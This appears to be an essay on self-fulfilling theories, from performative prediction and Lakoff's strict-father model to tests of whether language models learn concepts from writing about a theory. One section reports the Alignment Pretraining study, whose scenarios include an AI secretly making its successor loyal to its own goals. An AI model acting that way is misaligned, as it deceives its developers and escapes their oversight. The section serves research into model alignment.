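Some management scholars have argued that economic theories are self-fulfilling even when they are false. On this view, a company that believes its workers are selfish will monitor and pay them accordingly, and the workers will learn to act selfishly. In *Social Reality, the Boundaries of Self-Fulfilling Prophecy, and Economics*, Felin and Foss (2009) reply that there are important limits on which theories can be self-fulfilling. They also defend strong financial incentives, which they think can benefit both individuals and organisations.

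Fabrizio Ferraro, Jeffrey Pfeffer and Robert Sutton, whose work was among those criticized, responded in *How and Why Theories Matter*. They agree that theories become self-fulfilling only under certain conditions. People must know the theory and be able to act on it, institutions must change to match it, and its supporters must have the power to make those changes. They think economics often meets these conditions. Felin and Foss replied in *Performativity of Theory, Arbitrary Conventions, and Possible Worlds* that this argument still rests on a mistaken view of how theory relates to social reality.

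The option formula suggests that Felin and Foss are right that there are limits to how far a theory can change a market to fit it, and MacKenzie accepts a version of their point. He imagines that Black and Scholes had made a mistake in their algebra and published a formula that gave double the correct price. Even if every trader had adopted it, people buying options would have lost money steadily, and anyone who noticed could have profited by selling to them. The wrong formula might have set market prices for a while, but traders would eventually have abandoned it.

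But that protection comes from the losses, and many theories can be wrong without causing their believers any. A voter who wrongly thinks that conservatives reason like strict fathers loses nothing by it. A company that wrongly distrusts its workers does lose by it, but may never find out, because it doesn't see how they would have behaved if it had trusted them. Felin and Foss's argument is therefore strongest for theories whose errors cause large, visible losses, and much weaker for theories of personality, morality or politics.

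### Forecasts that create their own accuracy

In *Performative Prediction* (2020), the computer scientists Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues mathematically model predictions that influence the outcomes they are meant to predict. A bank's estimate of credit risk is a standard example. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) explains that customers who know how a bank judges them may change their finances to look safer, and then the bank's model stops working. A prediction can also make itself more accurate. If a bank charges people more because it expects them to default, the higher payments may cause some of them to default.

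Suppose an outcome is always 10 plus half of whatever somebody predicts:

outcome = 10 + 0.5 × prediction

Suppose a forecaster's predictions affect the outcome. She first predicts 0, and the outcome is 10. She then predicts 10, and the outcome is 15. She predicts 15 and gets 17.5. Each update halves her error, and her forecasts settle at 20, where the outcome is also 20. That forecast is accurate only because she issued it. If she had kept predicting 0, the outcome would have stayed at 10.

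A forecast can also make itself wrong, as when a warning of heavy traffic sends drivers to other roads. A forecaster might start by predicting 0 and then always predict the last outcome. If the outcome is 10 minus half her prediction, her forecasts run 0, 10, 5, 7.5, 6.25 and settle near 6.67. If it is 10 minus twice her prediction, they run 0, 10, −10, 30 and never settle.

Perdomo and colleagues call a point like 20 performatively stable. Write θ for a predictive model and D(θ) for the outcomes that occur once people act on its predictions. In the notation of *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future* (2024), a stable model θₛ satisfies:

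θₛ minimises Risk(θ, D(θₛ))

Risk is the average error. The formula says that no other model would do better on the outcomes that θₛ itself produces, so retraining on those outcomes changes nothing. A performatively optimal model θₒ meets a different standard:

θₒ minimises Risk(θ, D(θ))

Here each candidate model is judged on the outcomes it would produce. Perdomo and colleagues identify conditions under which retraining leads to a model that is both stable and close to optimal.

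Those conditions don't always hold. Suppose higher predictions also make the outcome more variable, with a standard deviation equal to half the prediction. Retraining still settles at 20, where the forecast is right on average but typically misses by 10, so its average squared error is 100. A forecaster who always predicted 10 would produce outcomes averaging 15 with a standard deviation of 5. Her predictions would be too low by 5 on average, but her average squared error would be 5² + 5² = 50, half as large. A forecaster who relies on retraining would never discover this, because her data come only from the outcomes her own forecasts produce. In some of the cases in *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021), the gap between a stable model and the best one can be arbitrarily large.

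A good fit is therefore weaker evidence for a theory when the data come from a world that already uses it. In the first example, someone who sees only the last rounds, where forecasts and outcomes are both 20, will think the forecaster has discovered how things are, though the early rounds show otherwise. Language models learn from a great deal of text written since a theory became famous, and that text is like the last rounds.

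### Family frames in campaigns

Democrats have used Lakoff's theory. Party leaders sought his advice, and Psychotherapy Networker's *Red Speak, Blue Speak* quotes the presidential candidate Howard Dean calling him "one of the most influential political thinkers of the progressive movement". In MacKenzie's terms, this is generic performativity. It was also effective if the advice changed what Democrats said, and Barnesian if it made them sound more like nurturant parents.

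Campaign advertisements provide a way to check this, because they go back long before the theory. Ohl, Pfister and colleagues (2013), in *Lakoff's theory of moral reasoning in Presidential campaign advertisements, 1952-2008*, looked for strict-father and nurturant-parent reasoning. Republicans were far more likely than Democrats to use strict-father language. Use of the two kinds of reasoning didn't differ across the period, between war and peace, or between recessions and better times. Democrats avoided nurturant-parent reasoning when they discussed specific social programmes.

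The lack of change over time is weak evidence that Lakoff's advice did not transform Democratic advertising. *Moral Politics* came out in 1996 and Lakoff became famous only around the 2004 election, so very few of the campaigns came after that. A modest increase in the last two or three campaigns could easily go unnoticed in a comparison that covers half a century.

The same result helps Lakoff in another way. Republicans can't have taken strict-father language from his books before he wrote them, so if they used it at a steady rate from the 1950s on, his books don't explain most of that use. The researchers did code the advertisements with Lakoff's own categories, and people looking for strict-father language may count any mention of discipline or crime. That would make the measurement less reliable, but it wouldn't suggest that the theory changed the campaigns.

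Later advertisements could in principle tell us more about Lakoff's influence, but only if researchers measure his frames. Papyrina, in *Analytic republicans and authentic democrats*, ran the broadcast advertisements of the 2020 presidential campaign through a program that counts words in psychological categories. Republican advertisements were more negative in tone and more analytic, and Democratic ones scored higher on authenticity. Papyrina interprets these differences using Lakoff's strict father and nurturant parent models. But negative and analytic language could fit many accounts of Republicans, and a single election can't show a trend.

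Even a clear rise in nurturant-parent language would make Lakoff's theory truer only of speeches, not of voters. The most relevant evidence about voters is Feinberg and Wehling's final experiment. Parenting ideals and politics were more closely linked among people told that the nation is like a family than among people told that it isn't. A public that kept hearing the family comparison might therefore come to fit the theory better. But the experiment can't show whether hearing the comparison strengthened the link or hearing it denied weakened the link, and nobody knows whether either effect lasts beyond the session.

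Lakoff's theory is unlikely to become self-fulfilling among voters under the conditions that Ferraro, Pfeffer and Sutton set out. Most voters have presumably never heard of it, and the strategists who have can rewrite a speech much more easily than they can change how its audience reasons. Even if the theory did change how people reason, that wouldn't help Lakoff explain why conservatives in the 1990s already held a particular set of opinions, because a way of thinking that people later picked up from his books can't have produced those opinions.

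### Text about AI and the behaviour of models

A theory may change a language model more easily than it changes a voter, because the model is trained on text. That text includes novels about murderous computers and technical papers on how AI systems might deceive their makers. If a model learns from such text how AI systems behave, and developers then tell it that it is an AI assistant, it might behave as the text describes.

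In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested this by training four language models, each with 6.9 billion parameters, that differed mainly in the text about AI they were trained on. The first learned from ordinary web text. For the second, the researchers filtered out most documents about AI and documents that portrayed other intelligent non-human beings negatively. They replaced the removed text, about 9% of the total, with other documents. The third and fourth learned from the unfiltered text plus millions of artificial documents, such as news articles, research papers and science fiction, which made up about 1% of the total. When AI systems in these documents faced a difficult choice, they did the harmful thing in the third model's documents and the right thing in the fourth's.

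The researchers then gave each model 4,174 scenarios, each with two possible actions. One of the actions was misaligned, meaning it went against what the AI's developers or users would want. In one scenario, an AI designing its successor can make the successor loyal to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to its own. The artificial documents covered situations like those in 2,671 of the scenarios. The researchers based the other 1,503 on textbooks and wrote no documents for them, to test whether the effects would carry over to them.

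| Training text | Misaligned choices, scenarios covered by the documents | Misaligned choices, other scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about misaligned AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

The documents about well-behaved AI had by far the largest effect. The effect was just as large on scenarios the documents didn't cover as on those they did, so the model had learned something more general about how AI assistants act. The effect on the covered scenarios alone could have come from little more than learning the answers, since the researchers had written about 2,800 documents for each question.

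The evidence that bad examples make a model worse is less convincing. With only two options, a model choosing at random would pick the misaligned one 50% of the time, so a score of 51% is consistent with having no overall preference. The increase also didn't carry over to the other scenarios. Filtering provides better evidence, because it lowered the rate on both sets. But it removed general writing about AI along with the alarming kind, so we can't tell which removal lowered the rate.

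Companies train models further after this first stage before releasing them, so Tice and colleagues gave all four the same additional training as assistants. When they also instructed the models to be helpful, honest and harmless, the one trained on ordinary text still chose misaligned actions 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the one whose training included text about well-behaved AI. The model whose training included text about misaligned AI ended up better behaved than the one trained on ordinary text. The researchers suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier for later training to remove. If so, the text about misaligned AI was counterperformative, although adding such text late in the first stage could leave a lasting increase in misaligned choices.

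The models were small by current standards, and the researchers trained only one for each condition, so some of the smaller differences may be due to chance. Choosing between two written options is also very different from acting in the world. Still, a drop from 45% to 9% is too large to dismiss, and the researchers got most of that drop even when they added the documents only in the last tenth of the first stage.

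The experiment shows that writing about a kind of agent can make a model behave as described when it plays that agent. If the agent is an AI assistant, the description becomes true, because the model is an AI assistant. The same could happen when researchers ask a model to answer as a conservative. If its training text often describes conservatives as strict fathers, the model may give strict-father answers on parenting, welfare and crime. Lakoff's theory would then be true of the model's imitation of conservatives, even if actual conservatives reasoned differently.

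## Which tests would separate a theory from the text about it?

A model that gives strict-father answers when it plays a conservative may have learned them from text written by conservatives or by Lakoff's readers. To find out which, researchers have to change one possible source and keep the others fixed. Some tests do this by applying the same analysis to a different theory, and others by changing the text the model learns from.

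### A false theory

The easiest test uses a null theory, one that is false but widely written about, such as astrology. Astrologers describe Scorpios as jealous and Virgos as fussy, so a team could write stories about jealous and fussy people, build a vector for each sign, and check whether the vectors sort new texts. The vectors almost certainly would, because jealous and fussy people do different things in stories.

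Astrologers claim that these traits go with birth dates. The team could test whether the model has learned this link by giving it short biographies that differ only in the birth date, 5 November or 5 September, and checking whether the November ones score higher on the jealousy vector. If they do, writing about astrology was enough to put a false link into the model. A link between strict fathers and conservatism would then need better evidence than its presence in a model.

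Several null theories together would provide an estimate of the bottom half of the likelihood ratio. Suppose a team tests 20 false but popular claims, from phrenology to the four humours, and finds the link in the model for 18 of them. The probability of finding a link when a claim is false is then about 0.9. The probability of finding it when the claim is true can't be more than 1, so:

likelihood ratio ≤ 1 / 0.9 ≈ 1.1

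If the team found the link for only 2 of the 20, the ratio could be as high as 10. The false theories would need to be about as famous and as clearly described as the theory under test. Otherwise the link might be missing only because people write less about them.

Nobody seems to have run this kind of analysis on astrology yet, but Shou and Guan (2026) did something fairly close in *Mechanistic Decoding of Cognitive Constructs in Large Language Models* by including a placebo. They tested the theory that people feel jealous when somebody outdoes them (superiority) in an area that matters to them (relevance). They also set each story on either a Tuesday or a Thursday, which shouldn't affect jealousy. In the later layers of eight models, superiority and relevance both predicted how strongly a story activated the jealousy vector, and the weekday had almost no effect. Steering gave the same pattern.

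The Tuesday placebo rules out the possibility that any vector would have worked. But nobody writes that Tuesdays make people jealous, so the placebo doesn't test whether the effect comes from what people write about jealousy. Telling the model that the narrator was a Scorpio would have been a much harder control, because people do write that Scorpios are jealous. Shou and Guan also set the "correct" jealousy ratings by a rule taken from the theory: 5 if both factors were present, 2 for superiority alone, and 1 otherwise. Agreement with those ratings shows that the models share the theory's view of jealousy, which they could have learned from psychologists' writing.

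### Rival categories

Categories from a rival theory are a harder test than a placebo, which is easy to beat. Liga, Yu and Magnini (2026) show how much such a test can change a conclusion in *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models*. In each of 14 models, they looked for the attention heads (components that bring in information from earlier tokens) that most affect moral verdicts. They copied a head's output from one prompt into another that differed by a few words, such as comforting or mocking a crying child, and measured how much the verdict changed.

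They picked ten heads per model this way, then tested whether those heads were specific to morality by using pairs about prudence, manners, taste and the quality of evidence. Five annotators had checked the pairs' categories without knowing which category each pair was written for. Before running any model on the new pairs, the researchers also wrote down what each possible result would mean.

The ten heads accounted for the same share of the total effect on moral pairs as on the others (ratio 1.00, interval 0.92 to 1.07). The ratio was 0.90 when the prompt left out the word "morally". So the heads contribute about as much to judging a rude remark or a risky shortcut as to judging a theft. The sparse autoencoder features that had seemed moral mostly responded to the word "morally".

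However, the models did have some separate representation of morality. When asked which category an act fell under, they agreed with the annotators 81–92% of the time. Removing the direction for moral words weakened moral verdicts by 2–11% in seven of the eight models tested, and weakened other verdicts less or not at all. A search without rival categories would have found a real representation but mislabeled it.

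Lakoff's theory can be tested by comparing the strict-father vector with vectors for a strict ship's captain and a strict judge. If those vectors sort conservative from liberal arguments just as well, the idea of family adds nothing, and a general liking for order is the better explanation. If the strict-father vector does better, that favours Lakoff's theory over this explanation, but the result could still come from writing about his theory, which also singles out fathers.

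### Scrambled labels and untrained networks

Some findings are artifacts of the method. In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people, and a standard analysis found brain regions that seemed to respond to emotion. Similarly, Méloux and colleagues ran 300 sentences from film reviews through a language model with random parameters, and a simple probe still did better than chance at telling favourable reviews from unfavourable ones. Even an untrained network passes on some information about which words a text contains. A strict-father probe might therefore work on an untrained network too, if the strict-father texts are the only ones that mention fathers.

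John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed a related control for probes in 2019. Researchers train a second probe on arbitrary labels and subtract its accuracy:

selectivity = accuracy on real labels − accuracy on arbitrary labels

If a probe gets 90% of the real labels right and 85% of the arbitrary ones, its selectivity is only 5 points, and most of its accuracy comes from memorising.

Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, adapted this control to concept vectors meant to detect whether a model recognises that someone is testing it. Noël randomly chose which text in each pair to label "test", which made the resulting vectors meaningless, and scored them in the usual way. They reached 70% to 116% of the published scores. In one model, the published vector had an AUC of 0.69 at its best layer, while the meaningless vectors averaged 0.70 or 0.72, depending on the prompt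 format. The two groups of test texts differed so much in vocabulary that a program that only counted words could separate them almost perfectly.

The wording of the prompts also mattered a great deal. Noël built vectors for the same concept from 36 combinations of prompts. Two vectors built with the same wording from different items were practically identical, with a cosine of 0.9995. Vectors built with different wordings had an average cosine of 0.37. A team looking for the strict father concept should therefore build the vector several times, from stories by different writers, and report every result.

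These checks take little work. According to Méloux and colleagues, if researchers repeat an analysis B times with scrambled labels, the smallest p-value they can obtain is 1/(B + 1), so 20 repetitions are enough to get below 0.05. A finding that fails the checks isn't evidence for anything. If it passes, it is really in the model, but its source is still unknown.

### Models that stop in the past

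A model trained only on text older than a theory can't have learned from writing about that theory. If it still links strict fathers with conservative positions, the link must have some other source. If the link appears only in a model trained on newer text, that would be evidence that it came from writing about the theory, although politics could also have changed between the two dates.

The model has to be trained on old text from the start. Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues (2026) point out in *Time Machine Experiments* that telling a current model to pretend it is in an earlier year, such as 1990, doesn't reliably remove its later knowledge. By late 2026 several teams had trained models on old text alone. The largest in the comparison below is talkie, which Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) describe in *Introducing talkie* and trained on 260 billion tokens of English from before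 1931. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) trained a smaller one, TypewriterLM. In *A Language Model from 1913*, they compared historical and modern models on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions on which guessing gets about 25%.

| Model | Training text | Parameters | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| TimeCapsuleLLM | 1800–1875 | 1.2 billion | 30% |
| Mr. Chatterbox | 1837–1899 | 0.3 billion | 34% |
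| GPT-1900 | up to 1900 | 3.3 billion | 37% |
| TypewriterLM | 1700–1913 | 7.2 billion | 43% |
| talkie | up to 1930 | 13 billion | 56% |
| GPT-2 XL | up to 2019 | 1.6 billion | 51% |
| Qwen3-4B | up to 2025 | 4 billion | 77% |

So the best historical model is about as good at these questions as a much smaller model from 2019. Some questions are unfair to it because they assume things nobody knew in 1930. Levine and colleagues trained a "modern twin" of talkie on web text, with the same design and amount of computation. Removing the unfair questions roughly halved the twin's lead on tests of knowledge, and the two models performed similarly on core language tasks. *Chronologic* (2026), a benchmark of how well models represent the past, ranks talkie below recent reasoning models, but above GPT-4o at writing passages that might have appeared in a given historical setting. Talkie may therefore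 be good enough to follow a speech about poor relief.

The usual methods for studying a model's internals also work on historical models. In the prototype *Who does Talkie say it is?*, Benjamin Breen turned single neurons in talkie up and down and recorded how its answers to "Who are you?" changed. But researchers have mostly used these models for other purposes. Yakura and colleagues, for example, had 240 people interact with either talkie or a current model, and found that talkie reduced its users' tendency to think people were more moral in the past. They warn that such a model doesn't establish what people of its period believed.

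Text written after a model's cutoff date can leak into its training data. Levine and colleagues found that talkie had learned about Franklin Roosevelt's presidency, which began in 1933, and even about the United Nations. A modern editor's introduction to an old book is enough to add such facts. Before testing for Lakoff's theory, a team should therefore check whether the model can complete sentences that only his readers would know.

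The larger problem is that the available models stop at the wrong dates for testing *Moral Politics*, which came out in 1996. Luo and colleagues list models that stop in 1963 or earlier, and others that stop in 2000 or later. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026), which presents Polish models trained on text from before 1918, mentions the ChronoGPT series, which has a model for every year from 1999 to 2024. Neither list includes a model that stops just before 1996. Talkie stops early enough, in 1930, but American conservatives had not yet spent decades arguing about federal welfare programmes by then.

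ChronoGPT could still help, because Lakoff became famous only around 2004. If the link between strict fathers and conservatism is about as strong in the 1999 model as in the 2010 one, his fame can't have added much. If the link grows sharply after 2004, his readers are a likely cause, but so is the growing hostility between the parties.

Researchers could instead keep modern text and remove the theory's literature, much as Tice and colleagues filtered out most writing about AI. Filtering out Lakoff's influence would be harder, because a search can find his name and the phrase "strict father morality" but not a speech by a senator who took his advice and never mentioned him.

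### Documents and languages

Asghari and Nenno suggest looking at training data to understand how models learn frames. A few developers, such as the research institute Ai2, publish the text their models learned from, so researchers can search it. Researchers can also use influence functions, which estimate how a model's output would change if a given document had not been in the training text.

The test should trace the link between the strict father and conservative politics, because dictionaries and novels alone could explain the concept of a strict father. If the most influential documents are letters to newspapers and speeches from the 1980s, that would favour Lakoff's account of how conservatives write. If they are textbooks and opinion columns about framing, writing about the theory is the better explanation. The result could easily be unclear, because thousands of documents may each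 contribute a little and influence functions are only approximate. Some speeches may also reflect the theory itself, as with the senator who took Lakoff's advice. Dates help rule this out, because a speech from 1985 can't have been influenced by *Moral Politics*, which was published in 1996.

Researchers can also vary the discourse by comparing models trained on different languages. This works best for a theory that is popular in one language and obscure in another. In Japan, for instance, many popular books say that blood type determines personality, a claim that research hasn't supported. A model trained on Japanese would probably link type A with conscientiousness, while one trained on English might not. This difference would show that the method can detect discourse, and researchers could then try it on a theory whose truth is in doubt.

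Each model would have to be trained on a single language, because multilingual models tend to represent a concept the same way in every language. *Lüshi-1840* (2026), which describes a historical model of Classical Chinese, cites a collection of single-language models covering 350 languages.

This comparison is a weak test of Lakoff's theory, though. He wrote about American politics, so he could accept that Polish conservatives think differently, and not finding the link in Polish wouldn't count against him. Finding it in a language with few Lakoff readers would be more informative. It would suggest that the connection between strict parenting and conservatism extends beyond discussion of his work, but translated American news could also explain the link.

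### A prediction that readers of the theory wouldn't expect

The tests so far use models. A better test may be to derive a new prediction from the theory and check it on people, since a prediction nobody has written about can't have come from the text.

Retellings of Lakoff tend to dwell on discipline and punishment, but his strict father also leaves his children alone once they are grown. People who hold this ideal should therefore want the government to be strict with those who have yet to prove themselves and to leave the rest alone, while someone who simply likes authority should want it to be strict with everyone.

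A survey could ask people whether they support monthly government inspections of companies' accounts. Half the participants would read that the inspections are for firms in their first year, and half that they are for firms with 20 clean years behind them. Most people will see more point in inspecting new firms. Lakoff's theory implies, more specifically, that people who score high on the strict-father scale will support inspecting new firms more than other people do, and established firms less. If they support both kinds of inspection more than other people do, the scale is measuring a liking for authority.

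If the prediction fails, that would count against Lakoff's theory, no matter how many models contain a strict-father vector. If it succeeds, that would be good evidence for his account of the ideal, although a general belief that people must earn their freedom would predict the same pattern without any reference to family. Before running the survey, researchers could ask several current models what Lakoff's theory implies about inspections. If they answer correctly, the prediction is less new than it looks.

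### A full design for the strict father

A stronger test of Lakoff's theory would combine several of these ideas. It would start with a model trained only on English text from before 1995, when Lakoff published a short version of the theory. Researchers would then train two copies a little further, one on Lakoff's books and the writing about them, and the other on the same amount of unrelated text from the same years. Comparing the copies would show how much the books and the writing about them add. Tice and colleagues got most of their effect from documents added in the last tenth of training, so adding the text this late should be enough.

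The strict-father vector, s, comes only from family stories that people wrote before 1995, because stories written by a current model would reflect its knowledge of Lakoff. None of the stories mentions politics, and the comparison texts are also stories about fathers and children, which avoids the main flaw of Asghari and Nenno's probe.

The team builds rival vectors for authority, from stories about ships and armies, and for punishment, from stories about courts and sports. It then removes from the strict-father vector whatever it shares with them, as Shou and Guan did with their factors. For a single rival vector a, of length 1, the calculation is:

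s′ = s − (s · a) × a

Here s · a is the strict-father vector's score on the authority vector. Suppose s is (0.8, 0.6) and a is (1, 0). The score is 0.8, so s′ is (0, 0.6), or (0, 1) after rescaling to length 1. A speech at (5, 1) scores 4.6 on the original vector and 1 on the new one, because most of its original score came from ordinary authority. If scores on the new vector no longer identify strict fathers in fresh family stories, the model has no separate strict-father ideal and the test stops.

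The team then scores 500 pairs of political arguments from speeches in Congress before 1995. Both arguments in a pair concern the same issue, and the speakers' votes determine which one counts as conservative. The team discards any argument with family words, including "coddle", "spoil" and "nanny". The result is the percentage of pairs in which the conservative argument scores higher on s′.

Chance would give 50%, and with 500 independent pairs it would rarely give less than 46% or more than 54%. The team could commit in advance to counting 60% or more as a link, 55% or less as no link, and anything between as undecided. The result must also be higher than the one from vectors built from scrambled labels.

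Finally, people who answered a parenting questionnaire two weeks earlier read the same arguments and rate how much they agree with them. If Lakoff is right, those with a strict-father ideal should agree with the arguments that score high on s′ more than other people with the same party and the same attitude to authority do.

| Model up to 1994 | Copy with Lakoff's discourse | People | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
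| Link | About the same | Respond as predicted | Strong support for Lakoff: the link came before his books, and it matters to readers |
| Link | About the same | Don't respond | Conservatives argued this way, but the ideal doesn't guide readers' opinions now |
| Link only before removing authority and punishment | Same pattern | Respond only to authority and punishment | A liking for order explains the link |
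| No link | Link | Don't respond | The discourse produces the link, so finding it in current models is no evidence for the theory |
| No link | Link | Respond as predicted | Lakoff may be right about people, but models learn the link from his readers |
| No link | No link | Either | The model or the method is too weak, since it misses a link that the added text states outright |

The team should treat any other combination of results as unresolved instead of explaining it afterwards. The result in the first row would be hard to explain if the theory were false, because the design removes writing about the theory and rules out the most obvious rival explanations. It still wouldn't prove that people use the metaphor of the nation as a family.

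Text from before 1995 contains similar theories. In the seventeenth century Robert Filmer defended kings as the fathers of their peoples, and Americans have long spoken of their Founding Fathers. A metaphor that both parties use shouldn't affect the result, since it would raise the scores of both arguments in a pair. *The Authoritarian Personality*, a famous 1950 book by Theodor Adorno and three colleagues, is a greater problem because it had already connected harsh upbringing with right-wing politics. The team would also have to filter out text about that connection, and would probably miss some of it.

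Finding enough text is also difficult. Levine and colleagues stopped at 1930 because later works are still under copyright in the United States, so text from the decades that matter most for Lakoff is the hardest to obtain. Much of it would come from scans. In their experiments, training on uncleaned machine transcriptions was only 30% as efficient as training on human ones, though simple cleaning raised this to about 70%. Online discussions need no scanning, and a post on talkie's Hugging Face page proposes using an archive, beginning in 1980, of the early discussion network Usenet. Its early users were not typical of Americans, but they did discuss politics.

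The computing cost is more manageable. In *Making a vintage LLM from scratch* (2026), the programmer Cristi Constantin reports spending about $80 on a historical model with 340 million parameters. A model that small would probably be too weak for political speeches. For a larger one, a common rule of thumb puts the number of operations at six times the parameters times the tokens. A model of talkie's size would need:

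6 × 13 billion × 260 billion ≈ 2 × 10²² operations

If a rented chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second and costs $3 an hour, that would take about 14,000 chip-hours and cost $42,000, not counting failed runs or preparing the text. Training the copies further would add little. A team without that budget could start by trying the vectors and the arguments on ChronoGPT's 1999 model, to find out whether such a model can follow the speeches at all.

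## What follows for learning human values from text?

Developers of AI systems have a practical reason to care where a model's concepts come from. They want their systems to act on human values, but nobody has written those values down as a complete set of instructions. People have written a great deal about what they care about, though, and value learning from text uses that writing to work out what people value. If a model that predicts human writing already represents what people care about, developers might only have to find that representation and train the system to act on it.

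### The hope

John Wentworth, who proposed the natural abstraction hypothesis, made the fullest case for this in a 2020 essay, *Alignment By Default*. He compares values with trees. A simulation of every molecule in a forest would contain all the information about its trees, but picking them out would take a lot of work. Yet neural networks trained only to predict often have a single neuron or direction for "tree", as his hypothesis predicts. He thinks the natural concept of a person would include the person's values, and that there is about a 70% chance that networks trained for prediction end up with a simple representation of human values.

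Developers then have to get a system to use that representation. They can train it on data about what people want, such as ratings of a model's answers, but ratings are only a proxy for values, since people may rate an answer highly because it looks good. Wentworth hopes that if a system already has a representation of values, using it will be easier than learning the quirks of the ratings. He gives this step a 10–20% chance if the first one succeeds. Multiplying that by the first step's 70% chance gives 7–14%, which fits his overall estimate of about 10%.

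These are one person's guesses, but the low odds on the second step are well founded. The ratings must be accurate enough to pick out values, yet too noisy for the system to learn how people produce ratings. Wentworth concedes that there may be no level of quality that meets both conditions. A model that predicts text well will also represent what people say about values, probably with separate versions for different groups and schools of thought. If the ratings reflect what people say, one of those versions may fit the ratings better than the model's representation of the values themselves.

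One reviewer of the essay distinguishes between what an ideal philosopher would conclude about human values and what people mean by "human values". A model trained on language will certainly have the second, but the reviewer calls it "a horrific mess of contradictory and incoherent things". Wentworth is confident only that the things people care about, such as trees and other people, are natural categories. He is much less sure that values are, since they vary more between cultures than the concept of a tree does.

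### Two current approaches

Anthropic relies on a model's existing concepts when it trains Claude with a written constitution. According to Nolan (2026) in *Fortune*, the company used to train Claude on a list of principles, such as choosing the least racist or sexist response. *Claude's Constitution* (Anthropic, January 2026) instead explains why the company wants the model to behave in certain ways.

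Explanations depend more than rules do on what a model has already learned. A model needs a concept of racism to follow a rule against racist answers, but to handle a new situation using an explanation of why honesty matters, it needs concepts of trust, harm and respect, which it learned from its training text. The explanations may also improve these concepts. Tice and colleagues' documents about well-behaved AI, for instance, changed how models behaved in situations the documents didn't cover.

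Another approach is to ask people directly. *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024) proposes a method called Moral Graph Elicitation, which collects people's values on "values cards" and records which of two cards participants judge wiser in a given context. For a teenager who is failing at school, one card might be about enforcing clear rules and another about finding out what is wrong. If participants judge the second card wiser, the graph records (context, first card, second card). A successor, *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025), proposes aligning institutions as well as AI systems with "thick models of value".

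The advantage of such methods is that participants can supply the categories. But if a language model interviews them and drafts their cards, the categories it learned from text can still influence the results.

### What people value, what they say and what theories say

Text contains at least three kinds of information about values. A biography may show what a woman valued by recording that she turned down a promotion to look after her brother. A speech declaring that family comes first records what she said she valued. A textbook's statement that conservatives prize discipline records what people value according to a theory. A model needs all three to predict text, and they agree often enough to be hard to tell apart.

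Questionnaires based on different moral theories can give opposite results for the same people. In *Mapping the moral architecture of effective and extraordinary altruism*, Law, Syropoulos and colleagues (2025) gave moral questionnaires to 65 people who had donated an organ to a stranger and to 176 demographically similar members of the public. On the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, the donors scored no higher than the public on care, and they scored lower on fairness and loyalty. On the questionnaire for morality as cooperation, the donors scored higher on loyalty to groups.

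Law and colleagues suggest that the care questions fail to separate the groups because nearly everyone endorses care, and that the fairness questions mix equal shares with rewards for contribution. An earlier study found slightly higher care scores among donors, and a difference that small is easy to miss with 65 people. The donors stood out on other measures, including how widely they extend moral concern. But a system that learned what a caring person is from answers to the care questions could not have identified the people who gave an organ to a stranger.

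People also describe their values in flattering ways. *On being better than average in values* reports that people rated benevolence as more important to themselves than to others, even when it ranked low among their own values. They rated power as more important to others, even when it ranked high among their own. A model trained on what people write about themselves would presumably learn that people are kinder and less interested in power than they really are.

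Developers should consider what people say as well as what they do. Economists call choices "revealed preferences", but some choices reveal little about values. In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) audited Twitter's ranking algorithm, which favoured posts that users were likely to click on, like or share. Compared with a chronological feed, it amplified angry posts hostile to the other political side, and users said these made them feel worse about their opponents. Users also didn't prefer the political posts the algorithm selected. Donating an organ is much better evidence of what someone values than a click, because it takes thought and demands a great deal of the donor, while a click takes only a moment.

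### A conservative who prizes nurturance

Some systems already use a theory of values to sort what people read. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025) describes a method that uses language models to label the values expressed in tweets, then re-ranks each user's feed to match that user's values. This kind of sorting could go wrong, for example, in an assistant that classified its users as strict fathers or nurturant parents and adjusted its advice accordingly.

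Dale, an invented user, votes Republican and wants lower taxes and longer prison sentences. He also thinks a parent's first job is to comfort and understand a child. He asks an AI assistant what to do about his daughter, who has been skipping school. The assistant has already classed him as a strict father because of his opinions on tax and crime, so it advises him to take away her phone and stand firm, when he wanted help finding out why she was avoiding school.

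The developers test the assistant on 500 conservatives and 500 liberals. They have no record of these people's parenting ideals, so they follow Lakoff's theory and label every conservative "strict father" and every liberal "nurturant parent". A system that sorts people only by their politics scores 100%.

Now suppose the developers ask the same people to choose between strict and nurturant advice about a problem in their own family, and 200 of the conservatives choose the nurturant advice while 100 of the liberals choose the strict advice. The system is right about the other 300 conservatives and 400 liberals, so it scores 70%, and it is wrong about two in five conservatives. Testing more people with the first set of labels would not have revealed these errors.

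Looking inside the model might make the developers more confident in the error. They could find that the strict-father vector becomes active when the model processes Dale's messages about taxes, and take this as independent support for the classification. But if the model learned the link between tax cuts and strict fathers from Lakoff's readers, the vector and the test labels come from the same source.

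The numbers in this example are made up, but people like Dale are common. In one of Feinberg and Wehling's samples, conservatives agreed with the nurturant-parent statements slightly more than with the strict-father ones. Wehling would probably class Dale as biconceptual, so the careful version of the theory accounts for him. Popular retellings often leave that version out, and a model may have learned mostly from those retellings.

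A real experiment comes fairly close to this case. In *AI and My Values* (Yun, Su and Wang, 2026), 20 people chatted with an AI companion for about a month. A language model then used the chats to predict how each person would answer a questionnaire based on Schwartz's theory of basic values. On a six-point scale, its predictions for each value matched people's own answers exactly 30% of the time and came within one point 64% of the time. That is better than chance, but two numbers picked at random from one to six would be within one point of each other 44% of the time.

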